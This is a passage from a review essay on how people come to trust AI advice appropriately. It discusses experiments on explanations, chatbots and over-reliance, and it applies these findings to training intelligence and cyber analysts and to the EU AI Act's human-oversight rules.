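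How often people followed the AI is more informative. Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight errors so that the figures were low for four, which was a useful warning, and misleadingly high for the other four. The next table shows how each figure changed the odds of following the AI, compared with seeing its prediction alone. A value of 1 means no change.

| Figure shown | AI right | AI wrong, figure low | AI wrong, figure high |
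|---|---|---|---|
| AI's confidence | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Accuracy for similar people | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

People followed the figures, so they relied on the AI more appropriately when the figures were right and less appropriately when the figures were wrong. The accuracy figure looks slightly better than the confidence figure in every column, but the two groups did not differ statistically significantly on the AI's errors. Nor did the groups differ in how well they thought they understood the AI, which is unsurprising because they saw only a number.

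### Asking the model or checking its record

The income study can't settle whether the forest's own confidence or the accuracy figure from its record is the better source, because the researchers chose only cases where both figures were above 80% or both were below it.

The record is clearly more accurate for the kinds of cases in the test set. For example, the 67% error rate on translated reports has a standard error of about five percentage points, while the forecasts in the terminal tasks were 13 to 41 percentage points too high.

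The model has the advantage of answering questions about tasks that nobody has tested. Its answers may have some value as guesses about which tasks are hard for language models, but an analyst could easily mistake them for knowledge of this particular model. A decision tree has a less obvious version of the same problem, because it places every new case in some group, even if the case is unlike anything in the record. For example, it would give a report about a power station's control equipment an accuracy figure based on ordinary office reports. The tutor therefore needs a way to indicate that it has no relevant record.

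A record also takes more upkeep, since somebody has to test the model again whenever it changes. Asking the new version about itself takes almost no effort, but finding out how overconfident it is still requires testing it on cases with known answers. Its self-description may also be out of date. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the training changed that behaviour, so the models partly described how they had behaved before it.

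A model's stated confidence can be combined with its track record. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes a method that stores a model's past tasks, its stated confidence and the results. For a new task, it looks up how often similar tasks with similar confidence succeeded. In tests with AI agents, skipping the 10% of tasks with the lowest confidence raised the success rate on the rest by up to 8.7 percentage points.

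A tutor for analysts could do the same, and keep the model's unsupported guesses separate. If the analyst asked about the power station report, the tutor could tell her that the model predicts that its label will be correct, but that nobody has tested the model on such reports. She would then check the label herself, and her answer would become the first entry in the record for that kind of report.

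## What experiments show about dialogue and calibrated trust

An analyst needs to learn from the conversation when to follow a model and when to override it, and a tutor with accurate facts about the model may still not teach her that. The most thorough test of whether conversation helps is a loan-approval experiment by He and colleagues. They found that conversation added little to understanding or trust compared with a dashboard, and that people followed more of the AI's wrong advice when given any kind of explanation.

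### Deciding on loans with an AI

Each of the 306 participants judged ten loan applications. They read eleven details about an applicant, such as his income and credit history, and decided whether he was creditworthy. They then saw an AI's prediction and decided again. The researchers picked the applications so that the AI was right on seven of the ten. In a pilot study, 20 people without the AI were right about 60% of the time.

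There were five groups of 61 or 62 people, and each got something different along with the prediction:

- **Prediction only:** no explanation.
- **Dashboard:** a page with a tab for each of five explanation methods, including feature importance, counterfactuals and the path through a decision tree.
- **Guided conversation:** the same five explanations from a scripted chatbot, which people steered with buttons and menus.
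- **Guided conversation about their own reasons:** the same chatbot, except that it pointed people towards the three features they had named as most important in their first decision.
- **Language-model agent:** a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, took typed questions and chose among the five methods to answer them.

Sessions averaged 22 minutes with the prediction only, 34 with the dashboard, 52 and 45 with the two guided conversations, and 62 with the agent.

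| What came with the prediction | Accuracy | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 76% | 70% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 86% | 85% |
| Guided conversation | 67% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 90% | 87% |
| Guided conversation about their own reasons | 64% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 85% | 85% |
| Language-model agent | 63% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 87% | 93% |

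The last two columns include every final decision that matched the AI's prediction. They follow from the published accuracy and agreement rates because there were only two possible answers and the AI was right on exactly seven cases. Rounding could shift them by up to two points.

People who saw only the prediction were slightly more likely to follow the AI when it was right than when it was wrong. The explanations made people follow it more often in both cases, and the difference nearly disappeared. With the agent, people followed wrong advice more often than right advice. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group scored below the 70% it would have got by accepting every prediction.

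Relative self-reliance was significantly lower in all four groups with explanations than in the group without them, and it was also significantly lower in the agent group than in the dashboard group. The evidence that explanations helped people accept good advice is weaker. The groups' differences in relative AI reliance (p = 0.026) were not significant at the threshold of 0.0125, which the researchers had set because they were testing four hypotheses.

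The self-reliance figures probably exaggerate the problem. The AI made only three mistakes, so each person had at most three chances to keep a correct answer when the AI's advice was wrong, and anyone who had made the same three mistakes had none. The researchers may have scored people with no chances as zero. That would help explain why people in the group without explanations switched to the AI's answer in 31% of all disagreements, even though the table implies 35% when the AI was right and 43% when it was wrong. The last two columns don't have this problem, and they still show over-reliance rising from 70% to between 85% and 93%.

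The comparison with the agent is also less reliable than the others because He and colleagues added the agent group later, outside their preregistered plan, and recruited its members separately.

### Small gains in understanding and trust

People who used the guided conversations did not differ significantly from those who used the dashboard on three questions about how well they understood the AI. The researchers also compared the three features each person named as decisive with the AI's own ranking of features, and the agent group matched it significantly worse than the other groups with explanations.

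This is a strange measure of understanding because it depends on which features the person herself used. Someone who realised that the AI gave too much weight to income, and therefore ignored income, would get a low score even though her insight was good.

Trust also changed little. People with the dashboard or a guided conversation found the AI more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did. The groups did not differ significantly in how reliable they thought the AI was or how much they trusted it overall, and conversation did not differ significantly from the dashboard on any scale. These tests don't fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that conversation led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard.

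A person's general tendency to trust machines mattered far more than the interface and had a correlation of 0.77 with their trust in this particular AI. The agent group tended to trust the AI slightly less than the other groups that received explanations, though this could be chance. It still followed at least as much of the AI's wrong advice, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the most serious over-reliance in the experiment.

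### Did people only think they understood?

He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who have seen an explanation think they understand a system better than they do. They note that people who rated the explanations as more useful or clearer were less likely to keep a right answer when the AI disagreed (correlations of −0.30 and −0.24).

The same data also count against this theory. People whose chosen features matched the AI's ranking better also kept fewer right answers (correlation −0.30). If that match measures real understanding, over-reliance correlated about as strongly with real understanding as with the feeling of understanding. An illusion should also have made the agent group feel they understood the AI best, but they tended to find it slightly less understandable than the other groups with explanations did.

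The illusion seems to exist elsewhere. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared useful explanations with empty ones and with none. People who got empty explanations made the largest errors in the test, averaging 3.05, compared with 2.87 for those who got none and 2.52 for those who got useful ones. Their satisfaction with the practice session did not differ significantly from that of the other groups. A research review in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) mentions a similar result, in which people trusted language-model answers equally whether the explanations were genuine or unfaithful, as long as they saw each answer on its own.

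So people often can't tell a good explanation from a bad one, but that doesn't mean this is what went wrong with the loans.

### Fluency, length and one-sided answers

Fluent wording could also explain higher trust. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added text written by a language model to charts that explained an AI's output. On five-point scales, the text raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. People with less experience of such charts gained more. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low, and several said the answers "sounded reasonable".

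However, fluency can't explain most of the over-reliance on the loan AI. People who used the dashboard or the guided conversations, both of which had fixed text, followed 85% to 87% of the wrong advice. The agent group followed 93%, so fluent wording could explain at most the difference of 6 to 8 percentage points.

The length of the conversation explains even less. People spent 18 minutes longer with the guided conversation than with the dashboard but followed wrong advice about equally often. Nobody varied the length of the answers, so long answers may still be more persuasive than short ones.

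Some of the 1,946 messages typed by the agent group asked for the agent's own opinion on whether an applicant was creditworthy. If the agent had agreed with the AI, it would have looked like a second adviser, even though it had no separate information. Language models also tend to be overconfident, which makes them bad second advisers.

People in this group also mostly asked about the prediction in front of them. They used the general explanation, which describes how one feature affects creditworthiness across applicants, an average of 3.6 times each, compared with about 14 times in the guided conversations.

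The most likely cause, which would also explain the dashboard result, is that the explanations were one-sided. If the AI wrongly rejected a creditworthy applicant, the explanation would make the rejection look well reasoned without telling the participant that the AI often makes mistakes on similar applicants. The skin-lesion study is consistent with this, since the only briefing that improved calibration there warned people about a weakness.

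He and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would have required another group that could ask how often the AI was wrong on similar applications.

Such warnings may also make people like an explanation less. Xuan and colleagues found that people rated a feature-importance explanation as less detailed when it came with a note stating what it couldn't show. Ratings rose again when the system then gave an explanation that did answer the question.

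### What a chatbot's answer should include

If one-sided explanations are the problem, people should do better when they have something to check the answer against. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The researchers had prepared all the answers in advance, so there was no dialogue.

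| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(With no explanation or sources, people agreed more often with the wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations led people to agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Sources led them to agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones. These sources were real and mostly accurate, but a chatbot's links aren't always. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support.

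Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may also have been more careful in other ways.

The design that best reduces over-reliance may not give the most accurate decisions. Suppose a chatbot were right 90% of the time and people followed it at the rates in the table. They would get about 74% of questions right with both explanations and sources, 72% with explanations alone and 69% with sources alone. Sources alone would give the most correct answers only if the chatbot were right less than about 57% of the time.

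People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. For example, one of Theta's answers included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, followed by figures that put the share at about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83.3% of the other wrong answers. Only three questions had such contradictions, so some of this difference may be due to the questions themselves.

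### Do follow-up questions help?

Kim and colleagues found that when Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, 65% of people wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask. When it added an explanation, only 28% did. This is a problem for any tutor that relies on an analyst's curiosity, because if the tutor starts with a satisfying explanation, the analyst may not ask whether the model is right.

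Even people who ask follow-up questions may gain more confidence than accuracy. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of these the person ended up with the same wrong answer. The participants then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-ups, such as asking ChatGPT why it might be wrong. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases and corrected a mistake in the other three. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

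This was a small study meant to generate ideas, but it suggests that some follow-ups work better than others. Across both rounds, people answered correctly 11 times after ChatGPT gave a wrong answer, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) studied 77 people who worked with a chatbot with plausible misinformation planted in it. Those who relied on it too much often went back to its answers during the task. The others tended to read the task carefully first, check the answer and then work more independently. A tutor that treated every return to the chat as a sign of careful thought would misjudge some learners.

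A human expert can do more by answering follow-up questions. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) asked 120 people to choose the best of three image-recognition models, which had accuracies of 84%, 72% and 57%. The models made identical predictions on the five images participants saw and differed only in their explanations, which highlighted parts of each picture. Half of the participants then discussed the explanations with an expert they thought was a chatbot, while the other half spent 15 minutes reading.

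The conversation raised the share of correct choices from 38% to 53% with one explanation method and from 82% to 92% with another, while reading hardly changed it. Many of the questions were about basics, such as what a deep learning model is or what the colours mean. People's trust also rose after the conversation, by nearly 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but this was trust in the explanation method, not in any of the models.

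For the test, Zhang and colleagues deliberately used images for which the better models gave more sensible explanations, so a learner could succeed by trusting whichever explanation looked sensible. Choosing images this way would be dangerous in a course, because an analyst who learned that rule would wrongly trust a model that highlights the right part of a picture but gets the label wrong.

### Learning first, then a test without the dialogue

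The main limit of the loan experiment for course designers is that people used the explanations while making their decisions. Nobody took a course and then worked without the explanations. The experiment shows how an explanatory chatbot affects analysts while they use it, but a chatbot that makes an analyst too trusting at the time might still teach her something that helps her later.

In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) separated teaching from testing. They taught 200 people how a model predicts income, then asked them to predict its outputs without any explanations. During the lesson, one group had a written report with all the explanations. The other group picked questions from a list and got the same explanations one at a time in a chat window. The chat group predicted the model's outputs significantly better (p < 0.004).

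The chat's questions and answers were fixed, so the benefit probably came from choosing one explanation at a time. The dashboard in the loan experiment also let people do this, which may be why conversation didn't beat it. TalkToModel did beat a dashboard, but the task was to look up facts about a model.

But Mindlin and colleagues didn't separate the model's right predictions from its wrong ones, so the study doesn't show whether learners knew which predictions to reject.

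The preliminary study *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* comes closest to testing a course on a model's failures. Its 42 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately weakened by training it on too little data. For example, the model predicted higher demand in strong wind.

In the learning phase, participants made 16 predictions and found out how far off they and the model were. The model did well on eight of these cases and badly on the other eight. Everyone could see graphs of how each feature affected the model's prediction. One group could also ask a chatbot about the graphs, and the other had a page of written questions and answers. Both groups then predicted new cases without this help.

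Participants' predictions were off by 99 bicycles on average, compared with 121 for the model. When asked to identify the range of values where the model was badly wrong, they chose correctly 33% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. The chatbot and the written page worked equally well.

The study had about 21 people in each group, so it could have missed all but a very large advantage for the chatbot. Neither group used the help much. The study also had no untaught group, and participants might have beaten this model without any lesson, because most people know that few others cycle in a gale. An analyst new to a job has less common sense about it.

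In 30 sessions, *SimXAI* (2026) replaced TalkToModel's conversational component with an improved one, and users scored higher on tasks about the model. Each version failed to answer 24 times, so the gain came mainly from better answers. The study compared two chatbots, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to build a chatbot in the first place.

### A chatbot that gives no advice

Another way to keep a chatbot from being too persuasive is to stop it from giving advice. In *Trust by Design*, Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel (2026) built a chatbot that asks students Socratic questions about how they would handle difficult situations at university. It asks one question at a time, uses only what the student has written, and gives no recommendations or interpretations.

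In Hassan and colleagues' pilot study, three students used the dialogue and one did not. On a standard questionnaire, the three rated their experience at 1.50 and the other student gave a rating of 0. Hassan and colleagues conclude that limits like these can produce appropriate reliance, but they didn't measure reliance, and the chatbot gave no advice for students to follow or reject. The difference in ratings also depends on the one student who didn't use the dialogue.

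Some of the interview evidence points the other way. One student said the chatbot tells you you're thinking correctly whether or not you are, which the paper presents as a sign that the chatbot doesn't flatter people. Another described it as "talking with someone real", a risky impression for a tool meant to limit its own authority.

The loan experiment offers better evidence about this approach, because one of its chatbots also directed people back to their own reasons. People who used that chatbot followed about as much wrong advice as people who used the dashboard. The chatbot still supplied the AI's prediction and explanations, so a purely Socratic tutor might do better. It could ask an analyst what in a report made her think of phishing. But she can't discover a model's error rate by reflecting, so the tutor has to tell her.

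### Making people decide before they see the advice

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* divides remedies for over-reliance into those that help people understand the AI and those that make them weigh the evidence themselves. A common remedy of the second kind has people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing. In an experiment by Buçinca and others, cited by He and colleagues, cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance.

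Committing to a decision before seeing the model's prediction is clearly not enough on its own to stop people from following wrong advice. Everyone in the loan experiment did this, and those given explanations still followed at least 85% of the wrong advice. The experiment had no comparison group that skipped the first decision, so it can't show whether people would have done even worse without it.

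The most obvious drawback is the extra work. If an analyst has to classify all 1,000 incident reports before she sees the model's labels, at three minutes each, she will spend 50 hours on work the model was supposed to save her. If she does this only for the 90 machine-translated reports, she will spend four and a half hours.

People may also cling to their first answer. In the loan experiment, those who saw only the prediction had a relative AI reliance of 0.35, so they usually kept a wrong answer when the AI had the right one. This habit would hurt the analyst on ordinary reports, where the model is right more often than she is. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* mentions research in which several remedies reduced over-reliance on language models without improving appropriate reliance, which could happen if people became more stubborn.

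The extra effort is easier to justify during a course, because the analyst needs the practice anyway and her first answer shows the tutor what she would have done without the model. At work, it would make sense to ask for her judgement first only in cases where the model has a known weakness, plus a few random ones to check that the list of weaknesses is still right.

None of these experiments tested whether people's trust rose and fell with an AI's reliability from case to case. The table shows what the main ones measured.

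| Study | Type of dialogue | What it measured | Understanding | Trust | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, loans | Scripted chat or language-model agent, used during decisions | Ratings, and decisions before and after advice | No gain over a dashboard, and worse on one measure with the agent | No significant gain over a dashboard | No gain over a dashboard, with the most over-reliance on the agent |
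| Kim and colleagues, experiment | None (one fixed answer per question) | Agreement with right and wrong answers | Not tested | More confidence in their own final answers | Better with sources, while explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers |
| Kim and colleagues, observation | Free chat, then suggested follow-ups | Accuracy and confidence | Not tested | Confidence in their own answers rose more often than it fell | Three of 47 answers corrected |
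| Zhang and colleagues | Typed chat with a hidden expert | Choice of the best model, and ratings | Better than after reading | Higher, but only in the explanation method | Not tested |
| Mindlin and colleagues | Fixed questions chosen from a list | Predictions of the model's outputs | Better than with a written report | Not tested | Not tested |
| *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* | Language-model chat in a learning phase | Accuracy and knowledge of the model's errors, without help | No difference from a written page | Surveyed, but not yet reported | No difference in accuracy from a written page |
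| Hassan and colleagues | Socratic questions without advice | User experience and interviews | Not tested | Interview comments only | Not tested |

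## Training intelligence and cyber analysts

Most experiments on trust in AI use crowd workers or students, who judge a few dozen cases and face no consequences for being wrong. Working analysts differ from them in ways that affect what they can learn about a model's limits and how they can learn it.

### How an analyst's work differs from an experiment

Analysts know their subject, so they can catch some of a model's mistakes without being taught its weaknesses. They may also come to the lesson with firm views about AI. In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022) write that cyber analysts are highly sceptical of automated tools because a missed attack can do so much harm. In the researchers' earlier study of a broader group, participants often agreed with the AI whatever its explanation showed. A course for analysts may therefore need to spend as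 much time on where the model is right as on where it fails.

An analyst also has to defend her judgement to a commander or policymaker. She can give them a reason such as "The model gets two thirds of machine-translated reports wrong, so I checked this one myself", but not just a feeling that the model looked unreliable. Practice with feedback may be enough to improve a crowd worker's decisions, but an analyst also needs to know the error rate and roughly how the testers measured it. British intelligence bodies commissioned CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) to study how to communicate AI-enriched intelligence to senior decision-makers.

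Experimenters can tell participants the right answer after every case, but analysts often wait much longer and sometimes never find out. Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes an analyst whose team took a month or more to establish the true figure. By then other people had adopted the AI's figure, and the team had to get them to tell their bosses it was wrong. An analyst who learns the answer a month later may not remember why she trusted the model.

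A course therefore has to supply old cases with known answers, but these are a biased sample. An archive of cyber attacks contains only the attacks that somebody noticed. If the model misses the same intrusions that human investigators miss, the archive will make it look more accurate than it is.

Analysts also have opponents who try to deceive them. In the invented incident-report example, 9% of reports are machine translations and the model is right on 80% of all reports. If attackers learned that the model does worse on machine translations and targeted offices that use translation software, the share of translated reports might rise to 30%. The model's accuracy would then fall to about 69% without any change to the model. A list of failure patterns could also help attackers fool the model, so an agency might have to keep its course material secret.

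### An AI junior for a human senior

*Simulated Cyber Analyst for Network Vulnerability Assessment* (Wang, Karpurapu and Holder, 2022) describes an AI assistant designed for the teams that protect US military networks. The AI plays a junior analyst who searches past incidents and reports on a network's weaknesses. The human is the senior analyst, who questions the junior's findings, decides what to fix and briefs the commander.

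Real incident reports were too sensitive to use, so the researchers generated artificial ones from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that known hacking groups use. A report includes the target's operating system, the suspected group, the techniques used at each stage, the vulnerability exploited and the effect on the mission.

Investigators are rarely sure who carried out a real attack, so Wang and colleagues added noise to their data. They coded each attack as a row of 191 yes-or-no entries, one per technique, and flipped 38 of them at random. This is a lot of noise, since their sample report lists nine different techniques and flipping 38 entries would on average remove about two of these and add about 36 that the attackers never used.

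Random noise is also a poor imitation of deception. A group that wanted to mislead investigators might copy one rival's habits, which would produce a consistent error that an analyst could learn to expect. Noise applied equally to every report produces few such errors. Anyone who wanted to use this simulation to teach the junior's limitations would have to add some consistent errors.

The researchers tried five methods of identifying the attacker.

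| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98.5% |
| Support vector machine | 97.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.2% |
| Decision tree | 88.1% |
| Random forest | 48.3% |

Wang and colleagues write that nearest neighbours and the decision tree did best, but their results contradict this. They chose nearest neighbours for the explanations because the decision tree's explanations, one of which was a list of eleven techniques, were too hard for novices. The choice may be reasonable, but nearest neighbours makes more than four times as many mistakes as naive Bayes.

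The junior's explanation lists the groups whose usual techniques are closest to those in the attack, and gives the distance to each as a confidence score. Showing several groups is sensible because it lets the senior analyst consider other suspects. But a short distance doesn't mean the answer is probably right unless someone has checked how often answers at that distance are right. The junior also predicts the attackers' next technique from the last two, based on how often that group used the three in sequence.

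In the testbed, the user sees three networks of ten or eleven nodes and has too few working hours to fix everything. Clicking on a node opens a window showing the number and severity of its vulnerabilities, the likely attackers, their probable next step, the estimated impact and the hours a repair would take. The window doesn't show how often the junior has been wrong. The user also can't question the junior in words, although that was part of the original idea.

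Once the user has allocated the hours, the simulation shows which nodes the attackers compromised. The outcome depends partly on chance, so a good decision can end badly. With only three networks, a learner who judged the junior by the results could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

Wang and colleagues named an experiment with human participants as an immediate next step. They don't appear to have published one, so nobody knows whether the explanations improve the team's performance. But the simulation automatically supplies the right answers, which a tutor like KITT would need.

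### What studies of working analysts found

In the largest of these studies, *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) asked intelligence professionals to describe a time when they had gained or lost trust in an AI tool. They collected 30 incidents from 29 people. Explainability and the tool's performance were the most common factors, and most incidents involved more than one factor.

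In a second analysis of the same incidents, Dorton found 27 instances in which someone's trust depended on what other people did with the AI. In ten, it depended on whether users or subject experts had helped develop the tool, and in seven, on who had prepared its data. One participant lost trust because the people labelling the training data had not been allowed to answer "I don't know". That is a good reason for doubt, and a course could include facts like it.

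Other reasons for trusting an AI were worse. A user quoted in MITRE's *ELATE* (2024), which poses questions for designers of AI tools, would trust the AI more if it had a better interface: "It would just need to look pretty sleek". Expertise in intelligence evidently doesn't stop people from judging a model by its appearance. In one of Dorton's incidents, analysts at another organisation said an AI's output must be wrong, but it turned out to be right. Because participants described memorable events from their own point of view, the interviews can't show how often their trust was justified.

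Nyre-Yu and colleagues logged the clicks of eleven cyber analysts at a large company before and after introducing an explanation tool. The analysts had to decide whether an automatic alert about a file needed further action, and the tool ranked the features that made the file look malicious or harmless. The analysts made little use of the tool, and their decisions became no more accurate.

One reason may be that the explanation didn't fit the analysts' routine, since it didn't appear with the model's verdict in the system where they handled incidents. The researchers also sent the analysts a questionnaire about trust, but the attempt failed almost completely because of the demands of the job. A course that relies on analysts to stop work and ask questions could fail for the same reason.

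The trial also shows why a model's published accuracy can mislead analysts. Other tools deal with obvious malware automatically, so the analysts see mainly the hard cases. Suppose a model is right about 950 of 1,000 files, including 891 of the 900 easy ones that automatic tools remove. It is right about only 59 of the 100 files that reach an analyst. If she is taught that the model is 95% accurate, she will trust it far too much.

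The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) argues that people generally can't absorb long explanations when their workload is high, and that such explanations belong before a decision or in a review afterwards. This favours teaching analysts the model's failure patterns in a course, then showing them a short reminder on screen while they work.

Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, studied how analysts become good at their jobs. They interviewed seven people in defence intelligence and excluded one whose role was too different. The other six worked on subjects such as cyber threats, shipping and terrorist groups. Each described a memorable piece of analysis from start to finish, and the researchers drew diagrams of the process and checked them with the analysts.

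The analysts had learned what was normal in their field partly by reading many routine reports. Hepenstal and colleagues warn that a tool that extracted names and places from these reports would save time but could leave novices less able to notice anything unusual. Six interviews about past work can't show that this happens, but two of Dorton's participants said they had already seen it, and that colleagues who depended on an AI could no longer spot its errors.

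Working with an AI can also build skill. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) tested 34 people on phishing emails and 24 on network intrusions. With a language model's help, participants raised fewer false alarms about phishing and missed fewer intrusions. The study also reports a learning effect when they later worked alone. Like the medical trainees who learned from annotated scans, they may have learned the task without learning where the model fails.

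In research funded partly by the UK's security agencies, Baber, McCormick and Apperley studied what an explanation for an analyst should contain. *Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis* (2021) presents their general framework of explanation and the guidelines they derived from it, the first of which is that an explanation should include relevant causes. Baber's short article on the same work, *Why Are You Telling Me That?*, adds that an explanation should cover why the system reached a decision and what follows from that decision, as well as the data and algorithm.

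The junior cyber analyst partly meets this standard because it estimates the damage an attack could do. A lesson on the model's failures should also cover the consequences of a mistake. If the model names the wrong hacking group, the commander may protect the wrong server, and the analyst should know that before she decides how carefully to check the model's answer.

### Work an analyst could have done herself

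Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, argues that analysts need different training for two kinds of output. AI-facilitated output comes from tasks analysts could have done themselves with enough time, such as sorting reports. They need little extra training to judge it if they check some of it against a sample done by hand. AI-generated output, such as a pattern found in millions of records, is beyond what analysts could produce alone, so they have nothing to compare it with.

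Ellison wants analysts assessing AI-generated output to ask whether the tool suits the question, whether its training data resembles the case at hand, and what the output represents. He also wants them to consider whether someone has planted false data, especially when a result matches what they expected.

Hand-checking is a good habit but a weak way to find failure patterns. If an analyst rechecks 50 of the 1,000 invented incident reports, she will find about ten errors, and only about three of them will be in translated reports. She will learn that the model is wrong about a fifth of the time, but probably not which kinds of reports it tends to get wrong.

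Ellison's distinction also leaves out whether anyone ever learns the right answer, which matters more for measuring a model's limits. No analyst could work out from millions of log entries which server attackers will try next, but analysts may learn from next week's attack whether the model was right. An analyst could attribute an attack to a group by hand, but she might never find out whether she or the model was correct. Failure patterns can therefore be measured for the prediction, even though it is AI-generated, but not for the attribution.

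His essay is not peer-reviewed and contains no experiment. Its most useful warning may be that many intelligence questions concern events with no close precedent. A course on failure patterns is of little help with such questions, so the analyst has to rely on her ordinary training.

### When to retrain

Failure patterns go out of date when a model changes, but not every change requires a new course. An analyst mainly needs to know whether to use the model's answer or her own, so she needs retraining when an update changes which one she should use. In the incident-report example, she gets 78% of translated reports right on her own and the model gets 33% right. The table shows what to do after an update if the new test also uses 90 translated reports.

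| New version's accuracy on translations | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | She is still better | Send her the new figure |
| 80% | Too close to call, with a standard error of about 4 points | Test more reports before changing the advice |
| 95% | The model is now better | Retrain her before she uses the new version |

The new version may also have weaknesses that the old one lacked, so the retest can't be limited to the old patterns.

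Finding the right answers takes the most work. If two experts each spent half an hour on every report, a test set of 1,000 reports would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's work. The experts could also agree on a wrong answer. Testing the next version on the same reports takes almost no extra labour, but attackers change their methods, so somebody has to keep adding new cases. Replacing a fifth of the set each year would take another 200 hours.

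Retraining also takes analysts' time. If 50 analysts each do 20 practice cases at three minutes a case, one round takes 50 hours, or 600 hours a year with monthly updates. A five-minute notice to the same 50 people would take about four hours, so it makes sense to save retraining for updates that reverse the advice.

A lesson about a model's limitations can also become outdated while the model stays the same. CREST's *AI and Senior Managers* (2021) warns that a model built on data from one time may not give relevant outputs later. An organisation could check for this by having experts label a random sample of recent reports every month. With 50 reports and 80% accuracy, the standard error is nearly six percentage points, so the sample would reveal a sharp drop in accuracy but not a slow decline.

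The National Academies committee expects that it will become harder to train people to keep an accurate mental model of systems that keep changing. It reports that researchers disagree about the remedy. Some want systems to show more about themselves in real time, while others think people under pressure will be too overloaded to look and prefer to inform them through training, briefings and reviews. Analysts could have some of both. The course could teach them how to recognise and handle a translated report, and the screen could show the current error rate, which the builder can correct on the day of an update.

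### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that overseers can properly understand the systems' capacities and limitations. Overseers must also be able to disregard the output and to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies how to test whether an overseer understands the limitations.

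These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *National Law Review*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include some police work, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even then, the Act would not cover many of the analysts in this section. It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to a military team's junior cyber analyst. Civilian cyber tools may also fall outside the high-risk rules because, under the Act's recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure. A police analyst who uses AI to assess the reliability of evidence is a clearer example of someone Article 14 is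 meant to help.
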